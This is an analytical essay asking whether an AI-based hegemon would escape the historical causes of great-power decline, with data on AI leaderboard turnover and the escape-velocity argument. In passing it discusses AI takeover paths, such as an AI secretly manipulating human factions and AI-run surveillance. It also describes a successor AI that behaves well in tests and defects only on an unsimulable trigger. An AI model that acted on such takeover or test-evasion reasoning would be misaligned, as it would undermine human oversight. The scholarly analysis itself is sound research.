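In *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation*, McDonald and Galambos (2024) study cooperation and war together. In their models, states can first integrate politically by cooperating, and then may fight. McDonald and Galambos run repeated random trials to see how ideology, population, tax rates and the cost of war affect the rates of state formation and conflict.

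A voluntary merger can reduce the number of states without increasing the leader's dominance. If three states have 50%, 30% and 20% of total capability and the two smaller ones merge, the leader then faces an equal. Merging can thus make a coalition against the leader permanent. The thirteen American states formed a federal union in the late 1780s partly so that European powers could not play them off against one another, and that union later became the leading power.

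## Would an AI hegemon lack the causes of decline?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that a dominant AI might never fall. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It argues that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

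They give four reasons why past governments were unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technologies that favour new values, and internal revolt. They think all four could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems would not age, major new technologies would eventually run out, and loyal AI soldiers and officials would not join a coup.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they say little about whether anyone would build one. They also assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which makes it close to Bostrom's singleton, whereas a hegemon still has independent rivals. Several of their arguments therefore apply to an AI hegemon only if it first gets rid of those rivals.

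An AI hegemon could be one system, many copies of one system, or a government or company that relies on such systems. Capability alone would not make an AI a hegemon. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7* that copies of a very capable AI might work for many owners, in which case they would not act as a single power.

### Unequal growth

Organski's late starters overtook the leader largely because they had more people. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but extreme scenario in which, because of AI and robots, output, innovation and military strength no longer depend on a country's population. A leader could then add workers by adding computers, and a small country might stay ahead of a large one.

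But its rivals could add computers too. Growth would depend on chips, electricity and raw materials instead of people, and a country that built power stations faster could pass the leader much as Germany passed Britain in steel. Rivals might also catch up sooner. If the leader grows by 100% a year and a rival a quarter as strong grows by 150%, the rival catches up in about six years. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to speed up the social and technological changes behind major shifts in power. Faster turnover would also mean more leaders per century, and so more chances for one to take over permanently.

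Unequal growth might end at what Bostrom calls technological maturity, when no major technologies are left to invent. No new industry could then give a late starter a burst of rapid growth. Before that point, an AI hegemon whose rivals also have AI would be as vulnerable to being overtaken as Britain was.

### Diffusion and the unused lead

A leader can stop diffusion from eroding its lead by defeating its rivals before they catch up. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. According to Grace's summary, his historical examples show leading projects a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The size of the advantage such a lead gives depends on the speed of progress. A project six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its follower if capability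 doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Bostrom also considers why human leaders have not fully exploited such advantages. His main example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells the chapter, describes two options discussed at the time. One was a preventive war against the Soviet Union, which the mathematician John von Neumann advocated and the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported. The other was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic weapons under the control of an international agency. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed penalties for violations. Stalin rejected the plan because the Western countries could have outvoted him.

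Bostrom gives several reasons for this restraint that might not apply to an AI. Governments are reluctant to risk what they already have. Leaders also have to worry that their own side will split, and an attack in the 1940s would have killed an enormous number of people and been very expensive.

An actor's reluctance to gamble depends on its goals, so an AI might be reluctant too. Suppose an actor can either keep 40% of the world's resources or take an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Count all the world's resources as 1. If the actor values resources in proportion to their amount, the gamble is worth 0.50 and the safe share 0.40, so it gambles. If it values them by the square root of their amount, the gamble is still worth 0.50 but the safe share is worth 0.63, so it keeps its share. An AI with the second kind of goal would refuse the gamble even with no voters or generals to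 restrain it.

The American lead may also not have been decisive. As a commenter on Grace's post points out, the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941–42.

Writing in the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies rarely give a small group this kind of advantage. An inventor usually gains most by selling the technology widely, and even in wartime it tends to spread through a whole coalition. He estimated that a $1 billion project would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a $100 billion project would need a 100-fold jump, so his estimate becomes less reassuring as budgets grow. Christiano accepted that a very fast and unexpected advance could give its owner a decisive advantage, but he thought such an advance unlikely.

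Diffusion would therefore still threaten an AI hegemon unless progress was so fast that copying took too long to matter. Carvalho similarly thinks the concentration of economic power would depend on how cheaply others can catch up with the best models. The lead has already passed from one AI developer to another.

### The rising cost of control

Part of what Gilpin's empires spent on government went to officials, who had their own interests and needed watching. Commenters on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post about whether one AI company could become a hegemon, argue that copies of one AI would have less of this problem because they could trust one another and delegate freely. They argue this would remove a limit on how large organisations can grow.

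Surveillance could also become cheap. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, renting eight advanced chips cost about $10 an hour, and that together the chips probably matched or exceeded the processing speed of a human brain. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of the world's eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. The price would have to fall 700-fold to bring this down to $1 trillion a year. Computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade in the past, and at those rates the fall would take about 11 to 37 years.

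A dominant institution might need far less. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be enough to control access to powerful weapons, stop people from leaving for space without permission, and possibly limit the spread of some ideas.

Experiments with current models give mixed support to the idea that copies work well together. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When rewarded for giving the same answer, two copies of one model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two humans. When rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the humans. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then both copies picked the same obscure answer.

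Copies therefore converge easily but struggle to divide up tasks without communication. A hegemon could fix much of this by numbering its copies and giving each its own job. Stopping them from making the same mistakes would be harder.

Naming a city also involves no conflict of interest, so it is weak evidence about trust. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool. Telling a model that it was playing with itself raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), coordination within groups of ten agents running the same model varied by model, and one reasoning model, Qwen3, tended to get stuck in loops.

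Models also don't normally treat their copies as themselves. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), fewer than 1% of the base models' answers identified an identical deployment with the model itself. Training can change this. After researchers trained models to understand "I" as something that can exist in many places, such as a set of parameters, the models treated any one instance as dispensable and favored having more instances, though the training data contained no such preference. A developer might be able to make copies act more like a single agent, possibly with unintended side effects.

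The cost of distance, which Gilpin also lists, has almost disappeared on Earth. In the sixteenth century a letter from Lisbon to Goa took about six months, whereas a radio signal can reach any point on the planet in under a tenth of a second. The problem would return if the hegemon spread to other stars. The nearest is more than four light-years away, so a copy of the AI there would wait over eight years for an answer. Finnveden and colleagues think distant branches could keep the same stored goals and settle differences by procedures agreed in advance. But they prefer a central authority to interpret complex goals, because separate branches might develop slightly different values and come into conflict.

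On a single planet, AI could plausibly make it much cheaper to govern people and supervise officials, but it would not reduce the cost of holding off armed rivals, who could use the same technology to defend themselves.

### Free-riding allies and consumption

If an AI hegemon's own systems could do all the work and fighting it needed, it could manage without allies, and so without free riders. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that parties who disagree could jointly design an AI system to enforce a compromise. An alliance could use such a system to collect each member's contribution.

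Members would first have to trust the system and then give it enough power to overrule them, which would already bring them much closer to a world state. Until its own systems could do everything, the hegemon would also depend on countries that supplied chips, minerals or sites for data centres. Free-riding would probably matter less than it did in NATO, but it would not disappear while the hegemon still needed partners.

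Consumption is easier to remove as a cause of decline. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems will be able to pursue a goal more single-mindedly than humans, most of whom also care about things like status and sex. An AI hegemon could reinvest nearly everything it produced.

If people still controlled the AI, they might consume as much as any earlier elite. But Carvalho's scenario suggests that rulers who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have less incentive to pay for public education or a basic income. This would lower consumption by making most people poorer.

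The hegemon would also have a new kind of protection cost, the cost of keeping its own AI systems loyal. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could use highly inefficient methods for this, because it could prevent competitors from using less carefully controlled AI. A hegemon with rivals would risk being overtaken if it used such methods. Suppose annual growth in per cent equals the percentage of output invested. A leader that spends 30% of its output on testing and supervising its AI, and invests the rest, grows at 70% a year. A rival that starts with half the leader's output but spends only 5% on this grows at 95% a year and catches up in about five years.

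### Succession and the drift of goals

An AI need not die and leave its generals to fight over the succession, as Alexander did. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that succession is the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity, so anything that helps solve it is a great danger. Finnveden and colleagues cite his view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also mention Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so most dictators evidently lose power in other ways.

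An AI would still need to preserve its goals, and digital storage makes part of this easy. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority value, it gets the wrong value about three times in 10,000. With nine copies, the error rate drops to about one in 80 million. Computation can be protected similarly, by running each step on several machines and taking the most common result. This raises the number of operations from w to roughly w log w, which is manageable even for very long computations.

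These figures assume errors are independent, which is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for a fire or an earthquake. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore keep copies in many parts of the world.

Error correction guarantees only that a computer stores data and runs programs faithfully. An AI that acts in the world also has to learn, and learning may change its goals if they are bound up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans. The meaning of a goal can also become unclear. For example, an AI that has to preserve democracy might face a world where voters can copy themselves. It would have to answer the new question of whether every copy should get a vote, and it would be hard to tell whether its answer sensibly applied the old goal or departed from it.

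Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and have them compare their conclusions. Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. A very cautious institution could also ban troublesome lines of philosophy, or halt technological change altogether, so that new questions seldom arose.

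They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift in these ways. They are less sure of this part of their argument because they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years of stability on Earth, since that is compatible with complete stagnation.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current AI agents keep to a goal. The agents managed a simulated share portfolio with orders to maximise profit, while messages and news pushed them towards reducing emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, drifted from its orders. The newer models, most of them from 2025, showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

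Some of them did worse when they inherited GPT-4o-mini's portfolio and the record of its decisions, and several continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to its assigned goal across the share-trading tests. In one version, the agents had to switch from cutting emissions to making profits partway through. Most of the models that inherited the older model's record put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones. This closely resembles the institutional inertia that Boswell blamed for the decline of past leaders.

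The experiments were small, with ten runs each, and stronger models have since appeared, but the results show how succession could go wrong without anyone dying. A long-lived AI institution would constantly hand work from one system to another, and each new system would need its predecessor's records to do the job. Resetting the new system would remove what it had learned along with the drift it had inherited.

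Drift need not keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that it levelled off in long conversations and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it. For example, if each exchange adds one unit of drift and removes a tenth of the existing amount, the total settles at ten units. If nothing removes drift, it grows without limit. But both studies cover only single tasks or conversations. An AI that learned for decades might also change its own parameters, and these experiments can't show what would happen to its goals.

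The safeguards depend on the copies not all failing in the same way. If a misleading argument has a 1% chance of corrupting any one supervisor, three independent supervisors would all fall for it one time in a million, but three identical copies given the same briefing might all fall for it one time in a hundred. Finnveden and colleagues therefore want to brief the copies differently, but Ballestero and colleagues' results suggest that copies remain quite alike even when they have a reason to differ.

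Replacing the AI with a better one is riskier still. Existing systems could test a successor in simulated situations, and they should recognise dangerous behaviour if they are at least as capable as the successor. But a more capable successor might behave well in every test and badly only in circumstances the testers could not simulate. For example, it could wait until it saw the prime factors of an extremely large number, which are easy to verify but practically impossible for the testers to find. Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for inspecting an AI's internal computations would expose such a plan. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for highly transparent AI could eventually develop it.

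An institution could avoid this risk by never improving its AI, but a hegemon with rivals would then fall behind. Caplan described a similar dilemma for totalitarian states, which must expose their future leaders to outside influences or risk falling dangerously behind freer countries. In both cases, only a power with no rivals left can choose successors in the safest way without falling behind.

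### Rigidity and rot

Olson's interest groups would have less influence over an AI that did not need their votes or labour. But in *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that many kinds of large system become rigid, including some that contain no people. His first example is software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, its parts become more dependent on one another, which makes further changes harder. A thorough reorganisation can help for a while, but people eventually discard almost every large program and write a new one.

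Hanson sees the same pattern in legal codes, firms and empires. Older firms grow more slowly, though they are no more likely to die in a given year than younger ones. Industries with many competitors keep innovating, but those dominated by a few firms innovate much less. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he proposes the general explanation that systems adapted to one set of conditions tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another.

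If he is right, an AI hegemon might decline even if its goals never changed. It would gradually get worse at pursuing them, because decades of adjustments would have made its methods hard to revise. This would be most dangerous for an AI that had eliminated competition, since nobody outside would be developing replacements.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offers as a counterexample the open-source software that runs the internet, which has lasted while companies such as Google and Apple have built on it. But that software has many independent contributors, so it may be closer to Hanson's competitive industries than to a hegemon. A commenter on *Can you think of exceptions?* argues that neural networks, unlike hand-written programs, do not seem to rot. An AI hegemon would still need factories, procedures and conventional software, and those could become entangled even if its neural networks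 did not.

Hanson leaves the question open. He asks what distinguishes systems that decay from those that renew themselves, and whether keeping a world government simple and modular would be enough to protect it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he adds that he had overlooked a more worrying possibility, that a world government could be competent but have bad values.

Rot also does the most harm when conditions change. A hegemon without rivals could freeze its technology and society, leaving it much less to adapt to. It would still face natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in 10,000 per century for the risk of a natural disaster destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years would be about 37%. They expect an AI civilisation to do much better, because it could run on nuclear or stored energy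 if dust blocked the sun for several years.

### Counter-coalitions

A coalition needs time to form. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation* argues that Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all did well at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate. When their expansion slowed, even bitter enemies such as the United States and the Soviet Union joined forces. An AI hegemon could escape this pattern by becoming too strong to resist before the others recognised the danger and organised a response. According to the post, this is much less likely if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years.

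An AI might also keep the coalition from forming. Qin won partly by dividing its opponents. Commenters on Grace's post discuss the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred soldiers defeated empires of millions with the help of disease and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo argues there that an AI takeover might also look like a war between human factions, with the AI secretly manipulating events or advising one side.

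But the opponents would have AI too, and some would have nuclear weapons. They could sabotage an AI project early by interfering with its training or attacking its data centres. And if a hegemon relied on many copies of the same software, its enemies might be able to exploit a single flaw in every copy at once. Finnveden and colleagues call cybersecurity their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need.

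"AGI and Lock-In" doesn't explain how an AGI-based institution would defeat an opposing coalition, because it assumes the institution already has uncontested dominance. It also mentions a peaceful alternative, in which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Without uncontested dominance or such an agreement, an AI hegemon would face opposing coalitions for the same reason Napoleon did.

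### Loss of consent

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who will obey. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish revolts that essential supporters join or tolerate from revolts that could succeed even if those supporters opposed them. Loyal AI in the army and police would prevent the first kind, and a large enough advantage in force would prevent the second.

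This also weakens Wendt's argument that an empire built on conquest would be unstable because its subjects would lack recognition. They might resent their position as much as earlier subjects did, but have no way to change it.

The argument requires AI to have replaced people throughout the economy as well as in the security forces. As long as people ran the power stations and made the chips, they could go on strike or commit sabotage. Replacing them would also make the regime entirely dependent on the loyalty of its AI systems, so drift in those systems or a badly chosen successor could do as much damage as a disloyal army does now.

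An AI hegemon could still lose consent abroad, as Athens did when it lost the support of independent cities. Other states could refuse to follow its rules or trade on its terms. It could ignore them only if it did not need their cooperation and they could not combine against it. At home, a stable AI institution might choose to keep some form of consent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it could prevent revolution while letting people change the system by voting.

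### Sorting the eight causes

Some causes of decline depend on human bodies, human appetites or the need for human supporters, and an AI hegemon could escape these even while it still had rivals. Other causes are the actions of rivals or partners. These would affect an AI hegemon much as they affected Britain, until it no longer had to deal with independent states.

The third group of causes arises at least partly inside the hegemon. An AI might fix these problems, but the known remedies include constant testing, frequent resets and a halt to innovation. All of these would slow it down, so it could safely use them only after all its rivals were gone.

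The table divides succession from rigidity, and consent at home from consent abroad, because they belong in different groups.

| Cause | Group | What would remain for an AI hegemon |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal growth | Any leader with rivals | Rivals with more chips or energy could overtake it |
| Diffusion | Any leader with rivals | Copying would narrow its lead unless it won first |
| Rising cost of control | Ends only after all rivals are gone | Governing people could be cheap, but holding off armed rivals would not |
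| Free-riding allies | Any leader with rivals | It might need fewer allies |
| Consumption crowding out investment | Human states | Human owners might still consume, and security would still cost money |
| Succession after a ruler's death | Human states | It would still have to vet new AI systems |
| Rigidity and drifting goals | Ends only after all rivals are gone | Rot or drift might continue even then |
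| Counter-coalitions | Any leader with rivals | A very fast rise might leave too little time for one to form |
| Loss of consent at home | Human states | It would depend on the loyalty of its AI systems |
| Loss of consent abroad | Any leader with rivals | Other states could withhold trade and cooperation |

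## Leadership among AI developers so far

Unequal growth, diffusion and counter-coalitions would still threaten an AI hegemon that had rivals. Today's AI companies offer a small test of how strong these pressures are. None of them is a hegemon, because none sets the main rules for the others. But they compete for a lead that outsiders can roughly measure, and the leader has changed often.

### Who has led, and for how long

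The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these 17, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

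Many of the 17 replaced an older model from the same company. A later table from Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, names the developer of each record-setting model. Grouping the records by company leaves nine changes of leader:

| Company | Took the lead | Model | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
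| OpenAI | April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | o1-mini | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | o3 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 84 by 1 September |

OpenAI led for 1,020 of these 1,267 days (about 80%). In seven of the nine changes of leader, a company regained the lead. OpenAI did so again in September with GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167.

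On Modelski's list, by contrast, no state that lost world leadership to another ever got it back. A company that drops to second place on a benchmark keeps its money, computers and staff, and is probably already training its next model. Changes at the top of the index are therefore a poor analogy for the fall of a leading power.

The margins are also tiny. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, but the uncertainty ranges on these four scores are about six to nine points wide. In the earlier edition of the scores that Epoch AI used for its comparison with GPT-4, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

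Other indices can show a different leader. On 9 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied on the index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task.

A company may also have a better model than any it has released. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release, and Epoch AI's table has no score for that model. An unreleased model could give a company the most important kind of lead, because a company that wants AI mainly for its own research does not need to sell it.

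The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* gives two possible explanations for the faster turnover. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals took unusually long to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. The company figures fit the first explanation better. After GPT-4, the first four completed company leads averaged 99 days, and the next four averaged 109. With so few cases, only a very large change would be detectable, and three and a half years is a short time to look for one.

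A model stays in the lead for about seven weeks, and a company for a median of 12 weeks. Every company in the table is American, so the lead has never passed from one country to another.

### How quickly others catch up

Diffusion is easiest to measure with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January, with an average gap of eight points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points. Open-weight models are close behind, but these estimates don't show the gap narrowing.

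Four months may be a slight underestimate. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of eight points represents nearly seven months of progress. The lags of individual models fall within this range. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152 in June 2026, seven months after a closed model first exceeded that score. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July, just over four months after a closed model passed that level.

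The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Developers may prepare their models for well-known public tests, which would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are on unfamiliar work.

One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. A leader that sells access to its model therefore risks helping its rivals, but it would lose revenue by keeping the model to itself. Catching up also takes more than matching a leader's test scores. As Ding found with earlier technologies, a country can invent or copy something quickly and still take decades to spread it through its economy.

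### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A lead of a few months would matter much more if a company could use its best model to build a better one before anyone caught up. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI also reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems.

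Research may have sped up less than the share of code written by AI suggests. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI reduces this to zero, they work only 1.7 times as fast, because they still have to choose problems, run experiments and interpret the results. The companies also compiled these figures themselves and have a commercial interest in reporting impressive ones.

Anthropic does not expect humans to lose control of the process soon. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic describes three scenarios and considers it most likely that AI will keep speeding up software engineering while people stay in charge of research. In another scenario, AI stays below the level of the best human engineers, and in the third it becomes capable of improving itself.

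METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some use it whenever better models help produce further improvements, while others require growth that keeps accelerating or needs no humans. Under the loosest definition, a programmer who develops AI models and saves an hour a week with an AI assistant would already be an example.

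80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* proposes a simple test of whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose a company doubles its research effort on algorithms while the number of chips stays the same. If the algorithms become at least twice as good, the company can run AI researchers that are twice as effective, and they can produce the next doubling.

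If each doubling of effort instead produced only 0.7 of a doubling in quality, the gains would shrink each round. The first doubling of effort would eventually lead to about 2.3 doublings in quality, a fivefold improvement, and then the process would stop. 80,000 Hours thinks past data suggest a good chance that the true figure is above one, though it could be below. Even if it is above one, the process would run into other limits.

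Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors studied these limits in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Two of them explain in the METR note that an acceleration could fizzle out for lack of data, computing power or experiments, or because AI became better at research without becoming better at much else. They don't think the evidence for any of these limits is overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain quantity in their models is how much a more capable AI speeds up progress in algorithms. They call their numerical estimates very loose and describe them as a first draft.

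*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds an economic feedback loop to the model, in which higher output pays for more research. Together with the technological loop, in which advances in one field of research help others, it can offset the tendency for new ideas to become harder to find. The economic loop matters for leadership because competitors can copy a company's ideas without gaining its revenue. A company whose discoveries leaked within months might still pull ahead if it earned far more than its rivals and could buy more chips.

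So far, the index shows little sign of a runaway leader. Progress has been faster since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. But several companies adopted the method, and the lead kept passing between them. The records up to June 2026 also lie close to a straight line, whereas a self-sustaining loop should eventually make them curve upwards.

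This evidence is weak because a point on the index has no fixed value in research or money, so usefulness could be compounding even if scores rise steadily. AI also began writing most of the code at Anthropic too recently to have had much effect on which developer leads.

### The escape-velocity argument

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* discusses whether one company or government could use superintelligence to become so powerful that no rival or coalition could effectively constrain it. The post responds to a public debate between the investor Gavin Baker and two people from Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas. According to the post, some of Anthropic's representatives think it is plausible that only one company will be left in the future.

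The post calls the point at which power becomes self-sustaining "escape velocity". To win, an actor must reach that point before its rivals can combine against it, so it has to outgrow their combined strength, not just the strongest of them.

Suppose a leader has a strength of 1.5, and three rivals have a strength of 1 each, don't grow, and need two years to form an alliance. If the leader's strength doubles every year, it reaches 6 by the time the alliance forms, compared with the alliance's 3. If it doubles only every five years, it reaches about 2, and the alliance can contain the leader.

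According to the post, a response is forming against Anthropic, whose revenue growth beyond $10 billion surprised many people. The post's examples are a price war started by Meta, a coalition of the largest AI companies in favour of open-weight models, and Anthropic's disputes with the US government.

These events only partly fit the argument. Meta would have reason to cut prices even if it weren't thinking about an AI hegemon, since cheaper products win customers. The price war also doesn't seem to have reached the top of the market. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, up from $4 and $20 for its previous model.

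The open-weight coalition is better evidence of balancing, because companies that release their models help one another narrow the leader's advantage. But the post calls this move symbolic. A working counter-coalition would share things that are harder to give up, such as chips, data or research results.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then suspended access to it and to the related Mythos 5, and later restored both. The news site ProPakistani attributes the suspension to a US government directive. Fable 5 had just taken first place on Epoch AI's index, so a single government could interrupt sales of the highest-scoring model without a coalition. Customers lost access during the suspension, but Anthropic kept the model and the ability to improve it. To stop a company from gaining a lead that rivals could not close, a government would have to control its research as well as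 its sales.

The post treats the government's disputes with Anthropic as the balance of power at work, and Anthropic's success in those disputes as a sign that the situation may be unprecedented. Both could be true, but almost any result would then fit the argument. Testing it would require stating in advance what share of revenue, computing power or research would count as escape velocity. The post suggests watching revenue growth for companies and shares of AI computing power for countries, but sets no threshold for either.

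Later events favour Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI regained the lead on Epoch AI's index within three months of losing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released further models, described in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The post acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals combined are still more powerful than Anthropic.

AI could also shorten the time a coalition needs to form. Governments and companies might use it to detect a threat, compare possible responses and draft an agreement in days instead of months. This would help only if they trusted one another enough to act on the result. It would help less if copies of one company's AI cooperate with one another better than AIs from different companies do, as commenters under the post expect.

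### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The post applies the same reasoning to states. According to the post, a fast transition to superintelligence would make the United States a hegemon, while a transition lasting decades would give China and smaller powers time to combine. One commenter objects that the power would more likely go to the developer than to its home country's government, or to no human organisation at all. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests that, for now, the US government still has more power than the developers.

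In January 2025, Amodei made the claim more cautiously, suggesting that the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help make better AI systems. Later that year, Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought argued in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that if growth keeps accelerating, a leading country could come to produce nearly everything without conquering anyone. When growth is faster, the same delay leaves a follower further behind, as with Bostrom's competing AI projects.

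Even with constant growth rates, the effect could be large. Suppose the United States, which has about a quarter of world output, grows at 30% a year because of AI while the rest of the world grows at 3%. Its share would reach half in just under five years and 99% in about 24. But if other countries adopted the same technology after five years and then grew equally fast, the American share would level off at about 52%. If the delay were four months, the lag Edwards and Emberson measured for open models, it would level off below 27%.

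Four months is too optimistic for whole economies, which also need power stations, factories and trained people. Still, the example shows how much Davidson's outcome depends on keeping others from catching up. The United States could try to prevent that by restricting exports of advanced chips, but this gives China more reason to develop its own chips and to get more out of those it has. The US AI industry also relies on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and on a Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce them.

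Greater output would not automatically give the United States control over other countries either. Its economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, yet it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. The war, like most wars, was worth only a limited effort to the United States. Superintelligence might make such efforts much cheaper, but a hegemon would also need other states to trade with it, join its institutions and accept its rules. They would have a reason to refuse if it openly tried to dominate them.

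An American lead might also never end in a clear victory. If AI improves gradually, with no sharp jump to superintelligence, rivals a few months behind could remain that close. The United States would then have to choose between accepting their progress and using threats or force to stop it, and China has nuclear weapons it could use in response.

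## Would several AI systems repeat the cycle?

If the leading countries and companies stay only months apart in AI development, several powerful AI systems could exist at once, with none able to dominate the others. Some might pursue their own goals, while others might serve a government or a company. The old cycle would resume if these systems kept overtaking one another and fighting for the lead. It would end without a conqueror if they divided the world permanently or agreed to merge.

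### One AI or many

The number of AI powers depends partly on how long an AI takes to improve itself, because a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Developers currently need months to train a major new model, so a leader four months ahead might complete only one round of improvement before its nearest rival started.

The leader also has to turn its capability into power before its rivals improve too. A cyberattack might wreck a competitor's training run within days, but cornering the market in chips or winning political influence would probably take years. Good computer security makes a world of many AIs more likely because it protects rivals from the faster method. But the same security would also stop a well-behaved AI from disabling a hostile one.

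Small leads might still add up after several AIs are established. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, extra land supports more cities, which produce more research and more soldiers, who capture more land. Against the game's built-in opponents, a player who gets ahead can usually keep growing until nobody can stop them. Human opponents tend to notice the danger and combine against the leader, and long games among human players often settle into two alliances of similar strength. AI systems could presumably notice the danger too. But players care only about winning and can talk to one another instantly, so they probably combine against a leader more readily than real states, which have often failed to do so.

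### What would drive the cycle without people

Different supplies of chips and electricity would be enough to make rival AI systems grow at different rates. Overtaking might become rare once every system used the best available technology, as Organski expected in a fully industrial world. Expansion into space could make it common again by opening up resources that some systems reached first.

Fear of a rival's later strength can also arise between any two parties that cannot make binding promises, whether or not they are human. Other motives for war may be more specific to people. Lebow found that standing was the most common motive for starting wars. An AI might not care about its standing, or it might learn to care from the human writing used to train it.

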